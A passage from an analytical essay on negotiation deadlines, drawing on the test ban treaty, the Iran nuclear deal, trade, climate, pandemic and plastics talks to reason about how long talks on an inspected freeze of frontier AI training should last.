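When negotiators met in January 1996, their draft contained about 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed wording. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes how the deadline changed the way they worked. In February, Australia and Iran each circulated a complete model treaty. Most delegations welcomed the drafts, but China warned against an artificial sense of urgency. The chair, Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, presented an outline in March and a clean text on 28 May. India, Pakistan, Russia and China had protested when he announced the clean text, but nobody called it premature once it arrived, because everyone knew the timetable.

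From then on, about 15 states did most of the bargaining, often in private. India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for giving up their weapons. The nuclear powers thought India was preparing an excuse not to sign, and hardly engaged with the proposal. Britain, China and Russia insisted that the treaty should take effect only if India, Israel and Pakistan also joined. India replied on 20 June that it would not sign, and would block the text if this condition stayed. Ramaker offered a more flexible formula the same day, but Britain and Russia rejected it immediately.

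The revised text of 28 June required ratification by 44 named states, including India. The United States at first supported the text unchanged because it feared that any amendment would cause the whole agreement to collapse. It then accepted one amendment because China would not sign without it. The amendment required at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to approve an inspection. Indian diplomats were furious that the text could be changed for China but not for India. In August India blocked both the treaty and the report that would have sent it to the United Nations in New York.

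Australia then took the text directly to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three. The negotiators had met their deadline, but the treaty has still not entered into force. As of August 2025, 35 of the 44 required states had ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, the US Senate had voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023.

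The deadline therefore had mixed results. Without it, talks on the bracketed draft might well have continued into 1997, and governments would have had more time to change their minds. But the negotiators met the deadline by keeping a condition that they knew India would refuse. It is unclear whether another year would have helped, since India objected to the disarmament terms as well as the ratification rule.

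India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since 1996, so the American law's condition for resuming tests has long been met. Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons* reproduces a version of the law that still contained this condition. The United States nevertheless kept to its moratorium. A right to resume is less useful once the capacity to use it has declined. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States would need 24 to 36 months to resume testing, partly because of safety and environmental rules.

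### Iran, 2013 to 2015

On 24 November 2013, Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on an interim nuclear deal, the Joint Plan of Action, which provided for inspections and payments. It would run for six months, renewable by mutual consent, and the parties aimed to conclude a final agreement within a year.

From 20 January 2014, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and installed no more centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching. It also halted the main work on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. Iran had to dilute half of its stock of about 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly 20%, and convert the rest to an oxide that is harder to enrich further. Enriching uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could visit the main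 enrichment sites every day. The freeze was partial, because Iran could still enrich uranium to 5% and continue its existing research on better centrifuges.

In return, the six powers suspended some sanctions and released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil revenue in instalments, two of which depended on Iran's progress in diluting its uranium. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in force, and American officials estimated that the oil sanctions alone would cost Iran about $5 billion a month. Iran received money while it talked, as Aruna did with her fee, but it was losing several times what it received, while she came out ahead each month.

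The parties missed their first deadline, 20 July 2014, and extended the deal to 24 November. They then extended it to 30 June 2015, with an outline due by the end of March. They agreed on the outline on 2 April and reached the final agreement on 14 July, after three more extensions of a few days each. Iran received another $2.8 billion during the first long extension and $700 million a month during the second, and it took further steps to make its enriched uranium harder to use. Critics in Congress and Israel said the extensions rewarded Iran for stalling.

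The freeze made those extensions tolerable. Without it, Iran would have had more centrifuges and more enriched uranium after every missed date, as happened in 2025, when it kept enriching during talks under an American deadline. The freeze let the six powers wait for better terms, while Iran could not improve its position much by waiting. The soft deadlines were still useful because each one forced the parties to decide whether to renew. But Iran had also elected Hassan Rouhani president in June 2013, after he promised to get sanctions lifted. As with Gorbachev, a change of leadership came before the successful talks, so their success can't be credited entirely to the design of the freeze.

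### What a freeze on training would have to work with

The three cases suggest four conditions that help a freeze hold. The last column shows where frontier training stands on each as of late 2026.

| Condition | Testing, 1958–61 | Testing, 1992–96 | Iran, 2013–15 | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | None agreed | None agreed, though seismographs detected larger tests | Daily access to the main sites | None agreed between governments |
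| Ability to resume | Slow for the United States, quick for the Soviet Union | Good at first, but declined over the years | Quick, but Iran would have had to rebuild its 20% stock | Quick, if staff and chips remain available |
| Payment in stages | None | None | Frozen oil revenue in instalments | None, though chip exports could serve |
| Stated end | One year, extended by two months, then none | Permanent from September 1996, unless others tested | Six months, renewable | None agreed |

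The first gap is the most serious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that shows how much work inspection would take. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of the paper's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. To enforce these limits, governments would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check what each large cluster was doing. They would also have to restrict research into better training methods, relying partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce those restrictions.

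Setting all that up could take longer than the talks themselves. An immediate freeze would depend on satellite images, power consumption, intelligence and leaks, which could easily miss training spread over small sites. A government could make the freeze easier to verify by limiting it to the largest runs at a short list of declared sites, with foreign inspectors present. This would be closer to the Iranian arrangement than to the test moratorium, but it would not cover undeclared sites.

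Resuming AI training after a freeze is easier than resuming nuclear testing was. Developers save copies of partly trained models, so they can resume an interrupted run where it stopped. During a freeze they can use the same chips to run existing models for customers, and their engineers have other work to do. This should make a leader more willing to accept a freeze, since it would not face Kennedy's eight-month delay if a rival cheated. But a cheating rival can restart just as fast. Diluting the uranium gave the six powers some protection even if the talks failed, but a pause in training gives no comparable protection unless developers delete models they have already built.

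Compensating China for the freeze is also awkward. The United States could license chip exports to China in monthly lots, releasing each lot after inspectors confirmed that the freeze was holding. Iran could spend its oil money on many things, but chips would directly improve China's position in any race that followed the freeze. Access to computing power in monitored data centres abroad might be safer, because the supplier could switch it off.

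### The price for the leader

Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, so the United States would lose its whole lead if it stopped alone for six months of talks. Even if China stopped too, they expect the next developer elsewhere to catch up within a couple of years unless the two governments could restrain it.

The leader loses less of its lead in a joint freeze, but how much it loses depends on cheating and on where the limit is set. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its rival secretly trains at a quarter of its normal speed. The leader would lose a month and a half of its lead in a six-month freeze, and all of it in two years. If the limit is instead a common ceiling at the leader's current level, a follower could openly train up to that level and erase the lead in about six months, though it could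 not overtake the leader without cheating. Catching up might take longer than that, because followers learn from each new model the leader releases and would have fewer to learn from.

A freeze would also cost developers money, because they would postpone sales of better models while still paying for data centres, and their chips would lose value with age. A government that thinks the race is very dangerous may accept all this in return for the safety of the pause. One that mainly values its lead will want a freeze that is short compared with the lead, ends on a stated date unless every party renews it, and releases everyone if inspectors find a violation. Even with these terms, it has to allow for extensions, since Iran's six-month freeze had run for almost 18 months by the time the parties reached agreement. A rival that cheated and progressed at a quarter of normal speed would close four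 and a half months of a six-month gap in that time.

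## Choosing how long the talks should last

Short deadlines did best in the 60/40 example, but both treaties were already written, and each side knew the value of both. Real negotiators have to draft a text and find out which proposals would work. If the deadline is too soon, they may sign an agreement with no real commitments, or fail to agree. If it is too far away, they may not change their positions until the last weeks. Talks on frontier training also can't go on indefinitely, because a freeze becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts.

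### Time to find the better proposal

*Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2012) models talks in which delay can be useful. Two parties each propose a treaty and prefer their own. One treaty may also be better for everyone, but only the party that proposed it knows this and can't prove it.

In the earlier example, an ordinary treaty is worth 60 to the side that drafted it and 40 to the other. Suppose a sound treaty, perhaps one with inspections that would work, is worth 40 more to each side, or 100 and 80. At most one of the drafts is sound. Each month of delay lowers the treaty's value to each side by 2. Either side can concede at any time, and if neither has conceded by the deadline, a coin toss picks the treaty.

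A government with a sound draft never concedes. One with an ordinary draft values its own treaty at 60, a sound treaty from the other side at 80, and an ordinary treaty from the other side at 40. In a quick decision, it concedes at once if it thinks the other draft is less than 50% likely to be ordinary. That threshold is the extra value of a sound treaty (80 − 40 = 40) minus the benefit of getting one's own draft (60 − 40 = 20), divided by the extra value of a sound treaty, or (40 − 20) ÷ 40.

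Suppose it puts the chance at 60%. In a quick decision it would hold out, and if the other draft was in fact sound, the coin would reject it half the time. With more time, the government learns from the other side's refusal to concede, because an opponent with an ordinary draft might have given in by now. After a little over two months its estimate falls to 50%. Neither side concedes for another two and a half months, and on the last day a government with an ordinary draft gives way. The best deadline is the shortest one that allows all this:

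(benefit of own draft ÷ monthly cost) × [turning point ÷ 2 + ln((1 − turning point) ÷ (1 − first estimate))]

= (20 ÷ 2) × [0.25 + ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4)] = 4.7 months.

The table applies the equations of Damiano and colleagues to other deadlines in the same example.

| Deadline | What a government with an ordinary draft does on the last day | Average result for each side |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at once | Holds out | 61.4 |
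| One month | Holds out | 59.4 |
| Three months | Concedes 31% of the time | 63.3 |
| 4.7 months | Always concedes | 66.6 |
| None | There is no last day | 66.3 |

A one-month deadline is worse than tossing the coin immediately, because the parties lose by waiting and learn nothing in that time. A deadline that is somewhat too short also does far more harm than no deadline. So when the parties mainly need to learn, and nobody profits from the delay, a designer who is unsure should choose the later deadline.

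Allowing time for talks is best only when the initial suspicion is moderate, which in this example means between 50% and about 75%. Within that range, the best length rises from 2.5 months to about nine as suspicion grows. Above it, the drafts are so likely to be equally ordinary that an immediate coin toss is better than delaying the decision to find out. The best deadline is also longer when delay does less harm or when each side cares more about getting its own draft. Damiano and colleagues cite Virginia's divorce law as a real case of matching the time to the dispute. It requires a year of separation if the couple disagree about a child and six months if they don't.

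The model also includes a random deadline, with the same chance of the talks ending at every moment. In every case, either an immediate decision or open-ended talks did at least as well. A random deadline gives nobody a last day on which to concede, so a date that everyone knows works better in this model.

In the model, the parties can neither leave early nor extend the deadline, so the problem of credibility doesn't arise. There are also only two parties, who lose equally from delay, and a coin toss always produces some treaty. In most talks among states, missing the deadline produces no treaty. A designer can't use the formula to set the number of months, but can use it to ask what the parties would learn by the deadline.

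### Time to write the text

Trade talks give a rough idea of how long drafting and bargaining take. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that the parties took 28 months on average from announcing talks to reaching a deal. By their estimates, doubling the number of countries lowers the chance of reaching a deal in any given month by about 36%, and including countries from different regions halves it. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner.

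Rounds of global trade talks have become much longer as more countries have taken part. The first, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months. The Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. Later rounds also covered more subjects, so the number of countries doesn't explain the whole increase.

The time it takes to negotiate a deal between two countries varies widely. The World Economic Forum (2016) reported figures from the Peterson Institute for 20 American trade agreements, which took about 18 months to negotiate on average. The one with Jordan took four months and the one with Panama more than three years. The average time from launch to implementation was more than three and a half years, less than half of which was spent negotiating.

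These averages leave out talks that failed. Konken and Lee (2020) counted 19 failures among 61 American attempts to negotiate bilateral investment treaties, and the failed trade and investment talks they studied lasted 1,137 months in total. The averages also include months when nobody was working, so they overstate how long drafting takes.

In April 2025 the American government set a deadline for trade deals that was far too close. It paused its new tariffs for 90 days and told other countries to reach deals in that time. A White House adviser had spoken of 90 deals, but with only days to go the government had two, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trade Deals Need More Than Ninety Days* (2025). One was a preliminary agreement with Vietnam whose text nobody had published. The other, with Britain, ran to five pages and mostly set out a framework for further talks.

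Arms control talks have taken about as long as trade talks. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe took 20 months to negotiate, the final Iran deal took about 20 months from the interim one, and the test ban treaty took about 32. An agreement on training frontier AI models would need definitions and inspection rules that are about as difficult to work out. If it has to be ready in six months, it will probably have to cover much less.

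### Haste and lasting agreements

An agreement that negotiators finish on time may not last. Pinfari tested this with 68 negotiation episodes in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005. He scored each from 0 to 1 on conditions such as time pressure, the number of disputed issues and how much a stalemate was hurting both sides. He then looked for combinations that regularly occurred with broad or durable agreements.

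Talks that combined time pressure with a painful stalemate often ended in broad agreements, as did talks that combined low time pressure with strong outside involvement. In the main analysis, durable agreements were associated with low time pressure in conflicts that were not very intense, and never with high time pressure. Pinfari concludes that haste does the most harm when many issues are at stake and decision-making is complex, as would be the case in talks on frontier training.

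The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Time pressure contributed less to the results than the other conditions did, and it dropped out of the simplest version of the analysis. Among 20 episodes from intense, stalemated conflicts with strong outside involvement, artificial deadlines were associated with durable agreements. The scores also counted a summit hosted by another country as a source of time pressure, and 39 of the 68 episodes had such a summit. The study is therefore better evidence about a few rushed days at a summit than about a one-year limit.

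In Pinfari's case study of the peace talks over Bougainville, in Papua New Guinea, New Zealand helped to start the talks but declined to set deadlines, and the rebel factions had time to agree among themselves before the official negotiations. When he compared the Dayton talks on Bosnia with the Camp David summit of 2000, he found that time pressure worked only on narrow, well-defined deadlocks. A designer of AI talks could therefore give the experts a loose timetable for most of the text and apply time pressure only to the few disputes that remain.

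### The limit set by growing computing power

Negotiators don't have unlimited time, which weakens the case for long talks. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a freeze on AI development can't last indefinitely on the same terms, because both sides may go on installing chips even if they stop developing stronger models. A state that cheats in the second year would then have more computing power than one that cheats on the first day, and would catch up sooner. The response window therefore shrinks even though the limits on models stay the same.

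In Gan's example, a follower is six months behind a leader. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap closes, so a follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up. Computing power doubles every six months in the model. Because research has diminishing returns, the follower's research capacity doubles only once a year, but that still cuts the catch-up time by more than half over two years.

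Gan then asks whether both governments would still choose to cooperate. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the rival resumes racing and the cheater gets 1.0.

Let *q* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation within the response window. Cheating is then worth 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) on average, and cooperating is worth 2.5. The two are equal when *q* is about 32%, so inspectors need at least that chance of catching a violation to deter cheating. They have to inspect more intensively if the window is shorter.

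Inspection also costs money, and neither government will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. At the cost Gan assumes, if a rival is cheating, this buys at most 0.056 findings a month, or one every 18 months on average. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of a finding, a period Gan calls the critical window.

| Months into the freeze | Time for a cheating follower to catch up (months) | Value of cooperating after paying for inspection (racing is worth 1.0) |
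|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the inspections would cost more than cooperation is worth.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both sides carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
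| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which raises the value of cooperating and makes cheating less tempting. The model stops applying after 31.8 months because Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and from that point the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

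### How much to trust the dates

Gan states which numbers are assumptions. No evidence supports the values that governments in the game place on survival and control. Gan chose these for illustration, along with the cost of inspection, the chances of catastrophe, and the 12 months that the follower has to respond if the leader cheats. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the 81% share to match them. Gan also assumes that computing power will keep doubling regardless of the treaty's terms.

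The general result needs far fewer of these assumptions. If chips accumulate during a freeze, the later a party cheats, the faster it catches up. A treaty that also limited new chips would slow that accumulation.

Changing other parts of the model could shift the dates substantially. When Gan replaced the game's mild risks with those of the full simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating. Its threat to resume the race was therefore not believable, like that of the frightened government in the earlier example. The threat became believable only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race safe enough, and cooperation could then hold until month 10.4. When the risk of catastrophe was much lower, cooperation was worth so little that it failed almost immediately at the assumed cost of inspection.

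The model also treats being overtaken as decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still wins the race to the most advanced systems, because its research is much faster once it restarts. A temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it to do something important, such as attack the leader's computer systems.

A 32% chance of detecting cheating in time means that cheating would succeed 68% of the time. That chance is enough to deter a government that judges cheating by its average result, as Gan assumes. But few governments would feel safe relying on it, and those that wanted a higher chance would have to pay for more inspection, which would make the last date earlier.

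### Talks that use up the same time

Gan's model begins when both sides pause under an agreement. The same reasoning should apply to an interim freeze, since chips also accumulate while negotiators talk, though this is an inference. On that basis, if governments freeze training and then negotiate for 12 months, the agreement they sign would begin with 6.9 of its 18.9 months left.

Iran's six-month interim freeze lasted almost 18 months. A similar overrun here would leave less than a month before the terms had to change. Finke recommends that the eventual agreement run for a fixed period, and negotiators would have to count the months of the freeze when choosing it.

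Talking without a freeze avoids this loss. In Gan's simulation of a full-speed race, the follower's catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months, because the leader keeps advancing. But the governments would still be racing while they negotiated limits on the race, and the models they agreed to freeze would be more dangerous by the time they signed.

### Limits based on breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026 would use breakout time as the standard for a pause. It borrows the idea from the final Iran deal of 2015, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a nuclear bomb. For AI, breakout time would be how long a skilled, well-funded team that broke the rules would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones. The proposal counts a model as dangerous if it could improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons.

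AI systems help to build their successors, so progress is likely to be fastest just before AI becomes dangerous. A harmless model might therefore put a party that breaks the agreement within a few months of building a dangerous one. For this reason, the proposal sets the limit well below the dangerous level, at an estimated breakout time of two to three years. Because the estimate could be badly wrong, the margin is meant to leave at least one year in practice.

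Governments could lengthen the breakout time by deleting the strongest models or by limiting how many chips anyone may hold. They could allow a stronger model if they allowed fewer chips. They could also tighten the limits later, for instance if someone leaked a more efficient way to train models.

According to the proposal, self-improving AI was only one or two years away, so lengthening the breakout time to two or three years would mean reversing some AI progress. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have to delete some of their best models. Developers can't recall models that the public has already downloaded, which limits how much progress a pause could reverse.

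The comparison with Iran is weakest on measurement. Physicists can calculate how long a given number of centrifuges needs to enrich a given amount of uranium, but there is no agreed method for calculating how close a country is to building a dangerous AI model. Governments could argue about that estimate for as long as NATO and the Warsaw Pact argued about troop numbers. The country with the best models would also have a reason to dispute the estimate, because it would lose the most from deleting them.

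Breakout time and Gan's response window measure different dangers. A leader might be far enough ahead to respond to a rival's cheating even if that rival were only months from a dangerous model. Still, the proposal suggests a remedy for talks that overrun. Each time the parties extended a freeze, they could reduce the number of chips in use or the strength of the permitted models to recover some of the lost time.

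### Choosing a length, step by step

The talks should last long enough for the negotiators to do their work, but end before the freeze becomes unsafe. In the example below, two states begin an inspected freeze on the first day of the talks. The inputs are invented, except for the two figures taken from the models above.

1. **Estimate the drafting and learning time.** Experts say they need four months to write rules for large declared data centres. The governments need about five months to find out which proposals are sound, as in the 4.7-month example. They can do both at once, so this takes five months.
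2. **Add the time to clear the text.** The two capitals need one month to approve a final draft. The talks must therefore last at least six months, and the last real concessions must come by the end of the fifth.
3. **Find the date when the freeze becomes unsafe.** Each state would need a month to restart training after it discovered cheating. In Gan's example, cooperation on those terms can hold until month 14.8.
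4. **Subtract the time needed after signing.** The parties need six months to install cheaper inspections, without which the agreement can't last beyond that date. This leaves 8.8 months.
5. **Subtract a reserve for delay.** Two months for an overrun leaves 6.8 months as the longest safe length.

The talks should last six months. They could last a few weeks longer, but the designer would be wise to keep those weeks as extra reserve.

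This answer depends heavily on how long restarting takes. If it took two months, the last safe date would be month 10.9, and the same subtractions would leave only 2.9 months for talks that need six. Asking the negotiators to work twice as fast would probably produce another five-page framework. The governments could instead let the experts draft for four months before the freeze began, so that only the last two months counted against the limit. But developers could use those four months to train their largest models, much as France and China finished their nuclear tests before the ban.

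Cheaper inspection would be a better solution if the parties could arrange it from the start. At half the assumed cost, and still with two months to restart, cooperation could hold until month 25.4, leaving 17.4 months for the talks. The designer should still start with a deadline about six months away if that is enough for the work, because a later one would delay the final concessions and use up time the agreement will need.

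## Deadlines where every state has a veto

When two states negotiate, each can judge what the other would lose if a deadline passed. A conference of a hundred or more states is harder to hurry, because many international bodies decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes only if no participating state objects. Consensus is slightly looser than unanimity, since a state that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it through. But a single government that prefers no agreement can keep objecting until any deadline passes.

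### One state that prefers no treaty

Suppose 20 states are negotiating a treaty. Nineteen of them would each get 50 from the treaty and 20 if the talks failed. The twentieth would get 40 from the treaty and 45 without it. The treaty would therefore make the 19 better off by a total of 570 and the twentieth worse off by 5. Under a consensus rule, the twentieth state can block the treaty. A deadline puts no pressure on it, because it prefers the outcome if the deadline passes without agreement, and an earlier deadline would only bring that outcome sooner.

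The other 19 states could pay the twentieth to agree. A little over 5 would be enough, which is small compared with 570. But once other states see a blocker get paid, they have a reason to claim that they too would be better off without the treaty. The 19 could instead weaken the text until the twentieth state prefers it to having no treaty, or sign the treaty without that state.

Even if few states prefer no treaty, a large conference will probably include one that does. If each state independently has a 2% chance of preferring no treaty, the chance that none does is 96% with two states, 67% with 20 and 8% with 128. Governments' interests overlap, so the 8% figure is too pessimistic, but a designer who invites every state should expect at least one to want the talks to fail.

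When one of two parties walks out, the talks end, but when one state in 20 walks out, the rest can carry on. Its threat to leave therefore matters only to the extent that the treaty is worth less without it. A state that wants no treaty would do better to stay, because leaving would give up its veto. In a consensus body, a walk-away rule against stalling is therefore mainly useful to the states that want a treaty, which can announce together that they will finish it elsewhere.

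### Vetoes in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether a veto makes people bargain harder. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three. Each student proposed a division and voted on all three proposals, and then one proposal was chosen at random to count. If that proposal had failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. In the first round, 87% of proposals passed when two votes were enough, compared with 70% when all three students had to agree.

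Part of this gap arises because three people agree less often than two. But individual students also refused more readily when they had a veto. Theory predicts that a student would be roughly indifferent between accepting and refusing about 30% of the money. Students refused such offers 48% of the time under majority rule and 64% of the time under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg think students under majority rule feared being left out of the next proposal. That fear was reasonable, because in the last ten games more than three-quarters of majority-rule proposals gave one student nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave everyone at least 30%.

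The delay under unanimity doesn't seem to depend on a strict order of proposals and votes. In *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) let 105 people in Vienna make and accept offers whenever they liked, while the money shrank by 10% every ten seconds. Groups took longer than ten seconds in 25% of games under majority rule and 46% under unanimity. On average, delay cost them 4% of the money under majority rule and 15% under unanimity.

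Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, compared groups of three and seven students. The share of first-round proposals that passed was lower in the larger groups, falling from 88% to 75% under majority rule and from 74% to 67% under unanimity. Larger groups were therefore slower to agree under both rules, but the gap between the rules did not widen. These were small groups of students, so the result may not hold for 128 governments.

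Alternatives to an agreement matter more under unanimity. In an experiment reported in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2018), players who would do well without a deal got better offers under unanimity. Under majority rule, the others often left them out of the deal because they had to be offered more for their votes. In the games in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of discussion raised the risk of a breakdown. Unanimity led to longer discussions and more breakdowns when the players' alternatives differed in value, but not when they were equal.

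A veto also makes bluffing attractive when nobody knows how good anyone else's alternative is. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025) shows in a two-round model that players under unanimity gain from appearing to have a good alternative, and that they can give that impression by refusing early. Players did this in an experiment testing the model, and groups reached agreement less often under unanimity than under majority rule. Paying the twentieth state to agree therefore gives the other 19 a reason to refuse.

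Unanimity did better in other experiments. Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, found that its inefficiencies disappeared when players could talk to one another. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2020), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, let groups of three chat before each proposal. In some games the groups had a reason to wait, because they began with $24 and, if they did not agree, the sum in each later round had an even chance of being $96. Each failed round also carried a 20% risk that the game would end with nothing. Under majority rule, 38% of groups settled for $24, compared with 9% under unanimity. Groups made $56 on average under unanimity and $47 under majority rule, because under unanimity a single player could stop the group from settling too early.

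A veto might protect a treaty in the same way when delegates are under deadline pressure to accept a thin text. But in most of these games, some division of the money would have left everyone better off than no agreement, so players used their vetoes to get a larger share. None of the experiments includes a player like the twentieth state under a fixed deadline.

### Seven dates and what they cost to miss

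Large conferences have set themselves many dates. The table shows seven from the past 25 years.

| Talks | Date set | Result | What missing the date cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doha trade round | 1 January 2005 | No overall agreement | Existing trade rules stayed in force |
| Climate, Copenhagen | December 2009 | A short political accord | Nothing until 2012, when the first Kyoto Protocol targets ran out |
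| Climate, Paris | December 2015 | A treaty, one day late | Almost nothing, since one more day was enough |
| Pandemic agreement | May 2024 | Adopted in May 2025, without a key annex | A year's delay |
| Annex on sharing pathogens | May 2026 | Unfinished, now due in May 2027 | Nobody can sign the pandemic agreement yet |
| Plastics treaty | End of 2024 | Unfinished, next session in March 2027 | Plastic production continues without a global limit |
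| Autonomous weapons | End of 2026, a date the UN Secretary-General proposed | Two more years to draft rules | States go on developing the weapons |

In most of these cases, the states least keen on an agreement lost little or nothing when the deadline passed. The Doha round is the plainest example. Members of the World Trade Organization, GATT's successor, opened it in November 2001 and generally had to accept the whole package or none of it, so a dispute over one subject could hold up everything else. They missed the 2005 deadline and then a target of the end of 2006. The expiry of the American negotiating authority had helped to finish the Uruguay Round, but a similar expiry in 2007 did not help to finish Doha. In July 2008 ministers came close to a deal, but the talks broke down, largely because India and the United States disagreed over when developing countries could raise farm tariffs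 against a surge of imports. Members did finish an agreement on customs procedures in 2013 by separating it from the rest of the package, but by 2015 they could not even agree to reaffirm the round's mandate.

### How Paris met its date

The climate talks allow a closer comparison, because Copenhagen and Paris had nearly the same members and the same consensus rule. In 2007 governments gave themselves two years to reach a deal at Copenhagen. More than a hundred leaders came, and on the last night the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa wrote a short accord among themselves. A handful of states, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, refused to adopt it, so the conference could only "take note" of the text. A year later in Cancún, Bolivia alone objected to a set of decisions containing much of the same material. The chair ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto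 and adopted them anyway. A chair would hardly try this with the United States or China, so the consensus rule protects powerful states more than it protects countries like Bolivia.

In 2011 governments set a new deadline, the end of 2015, and this time they changed what they had to agree on. Under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States and China announced their targets together in November 2014, and most other countries submitted theirs before the conference opened. Few delegations therefore had to make a painful concession on the last night. One late problem was that the final draft said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, which might have obliged the American president to seek the Senate's approval. The organisers treated the word as a clerical error and changed it to "should".

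The deadline probably did help, because it gave governments a common date for publishing their targets. But they met it largely by removing the most disputed decisions from the text. Their combined pledges fell well short of the temperature goal they had just adopted. An agreement on frontier training that let each government choose its own cap would be similarly easy to finish on time but would do little to stop a race.

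### Postponing the hardest part

The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began work on a pandemic agreement in December 2021 and planned to adopt it in May 2024. They missed that deadline, extended it by a year and met the new one. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, stopped taking part in January 2025, and the remaining states settled the text that April.

The WHO's assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, although its members prefer consensus. Slovakia disliked the text of one proposed treaty and asked for a vote in committee, where 124 states voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Slovakia. In a body that could act only by consensus, Slovakia could have demanded concessions in return for not objecting.

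The states had managed to finish by leaving the hardest subject to an annex. The annex is meant to ensure that countries quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and that they get a fair share of the resulting vaccines and treatments. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Developing countries fear that this would leave them no way to claim the benefits.

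Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the PABS annex to WHO's Pandemic Agreement. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains that states need the annex before they can sign and ratify the main agreement, and that the talks were extended to May 2027 or an earlier special session. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report for a network that campaigns for developing countries, describes a calm meeting in September 2026 at which some delegations said there was no reason to rush. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), a statement from 13 November, shows that members were still aiming for May 2027.

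Tying the signatures to the annex gives states a reason to avoid delay, which most of the talks in the table lack. It also protects developing countries, which would have lost much of their leverage if the main agreement had taken effect first. But the risk of delay is that there will be no working rules when the next pandemic comes, and since nobody knows when that will be, each extra month seems to add little risk. As in the 60/40 example, talks run long when the parties lose little by waiting.

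### Plastics and the pull of the least willing

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly called for a binding treaty on plastic pollution covering the full life cycle of plastic, including production. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) notes that the talks began with a two-year timeline. At the second session, in 2023, delegates argued for about two days over whether they could ever vote. They never settled the question, so in practice they have worked by consensus. They missed the 2024 deadline at talks in Busan, South Korea. The New Indian Express' *UN Plastics treaty talks regain momentum* reports that the next attempt, in Geneva in August 2025, also collapsed.

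The dispute over the plastics treaty is mainly about production. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reported on 5 December 2026 that about 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth in production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit. The chair, Julio Cordano, had just circulated a guide for negotiators with optional wording that would exclude production, or production levels, from the treaty. Environmental groups accused him of favouring the plastics industry. He replied that everyone had to be able to accept the text.

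He has a point under a consensus rule. If the producers prefer no treaty to one with limits, the full conference can only adopt a treaty without limits, and a chair who wants a result by March 2027 has to move the text toward one. The 100 countries can accept this or keep waiting, which also suits the producers. Cordano told The New Indian Express that the talks had run past their original timeline but "should not rush into an outcome" (*Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*).

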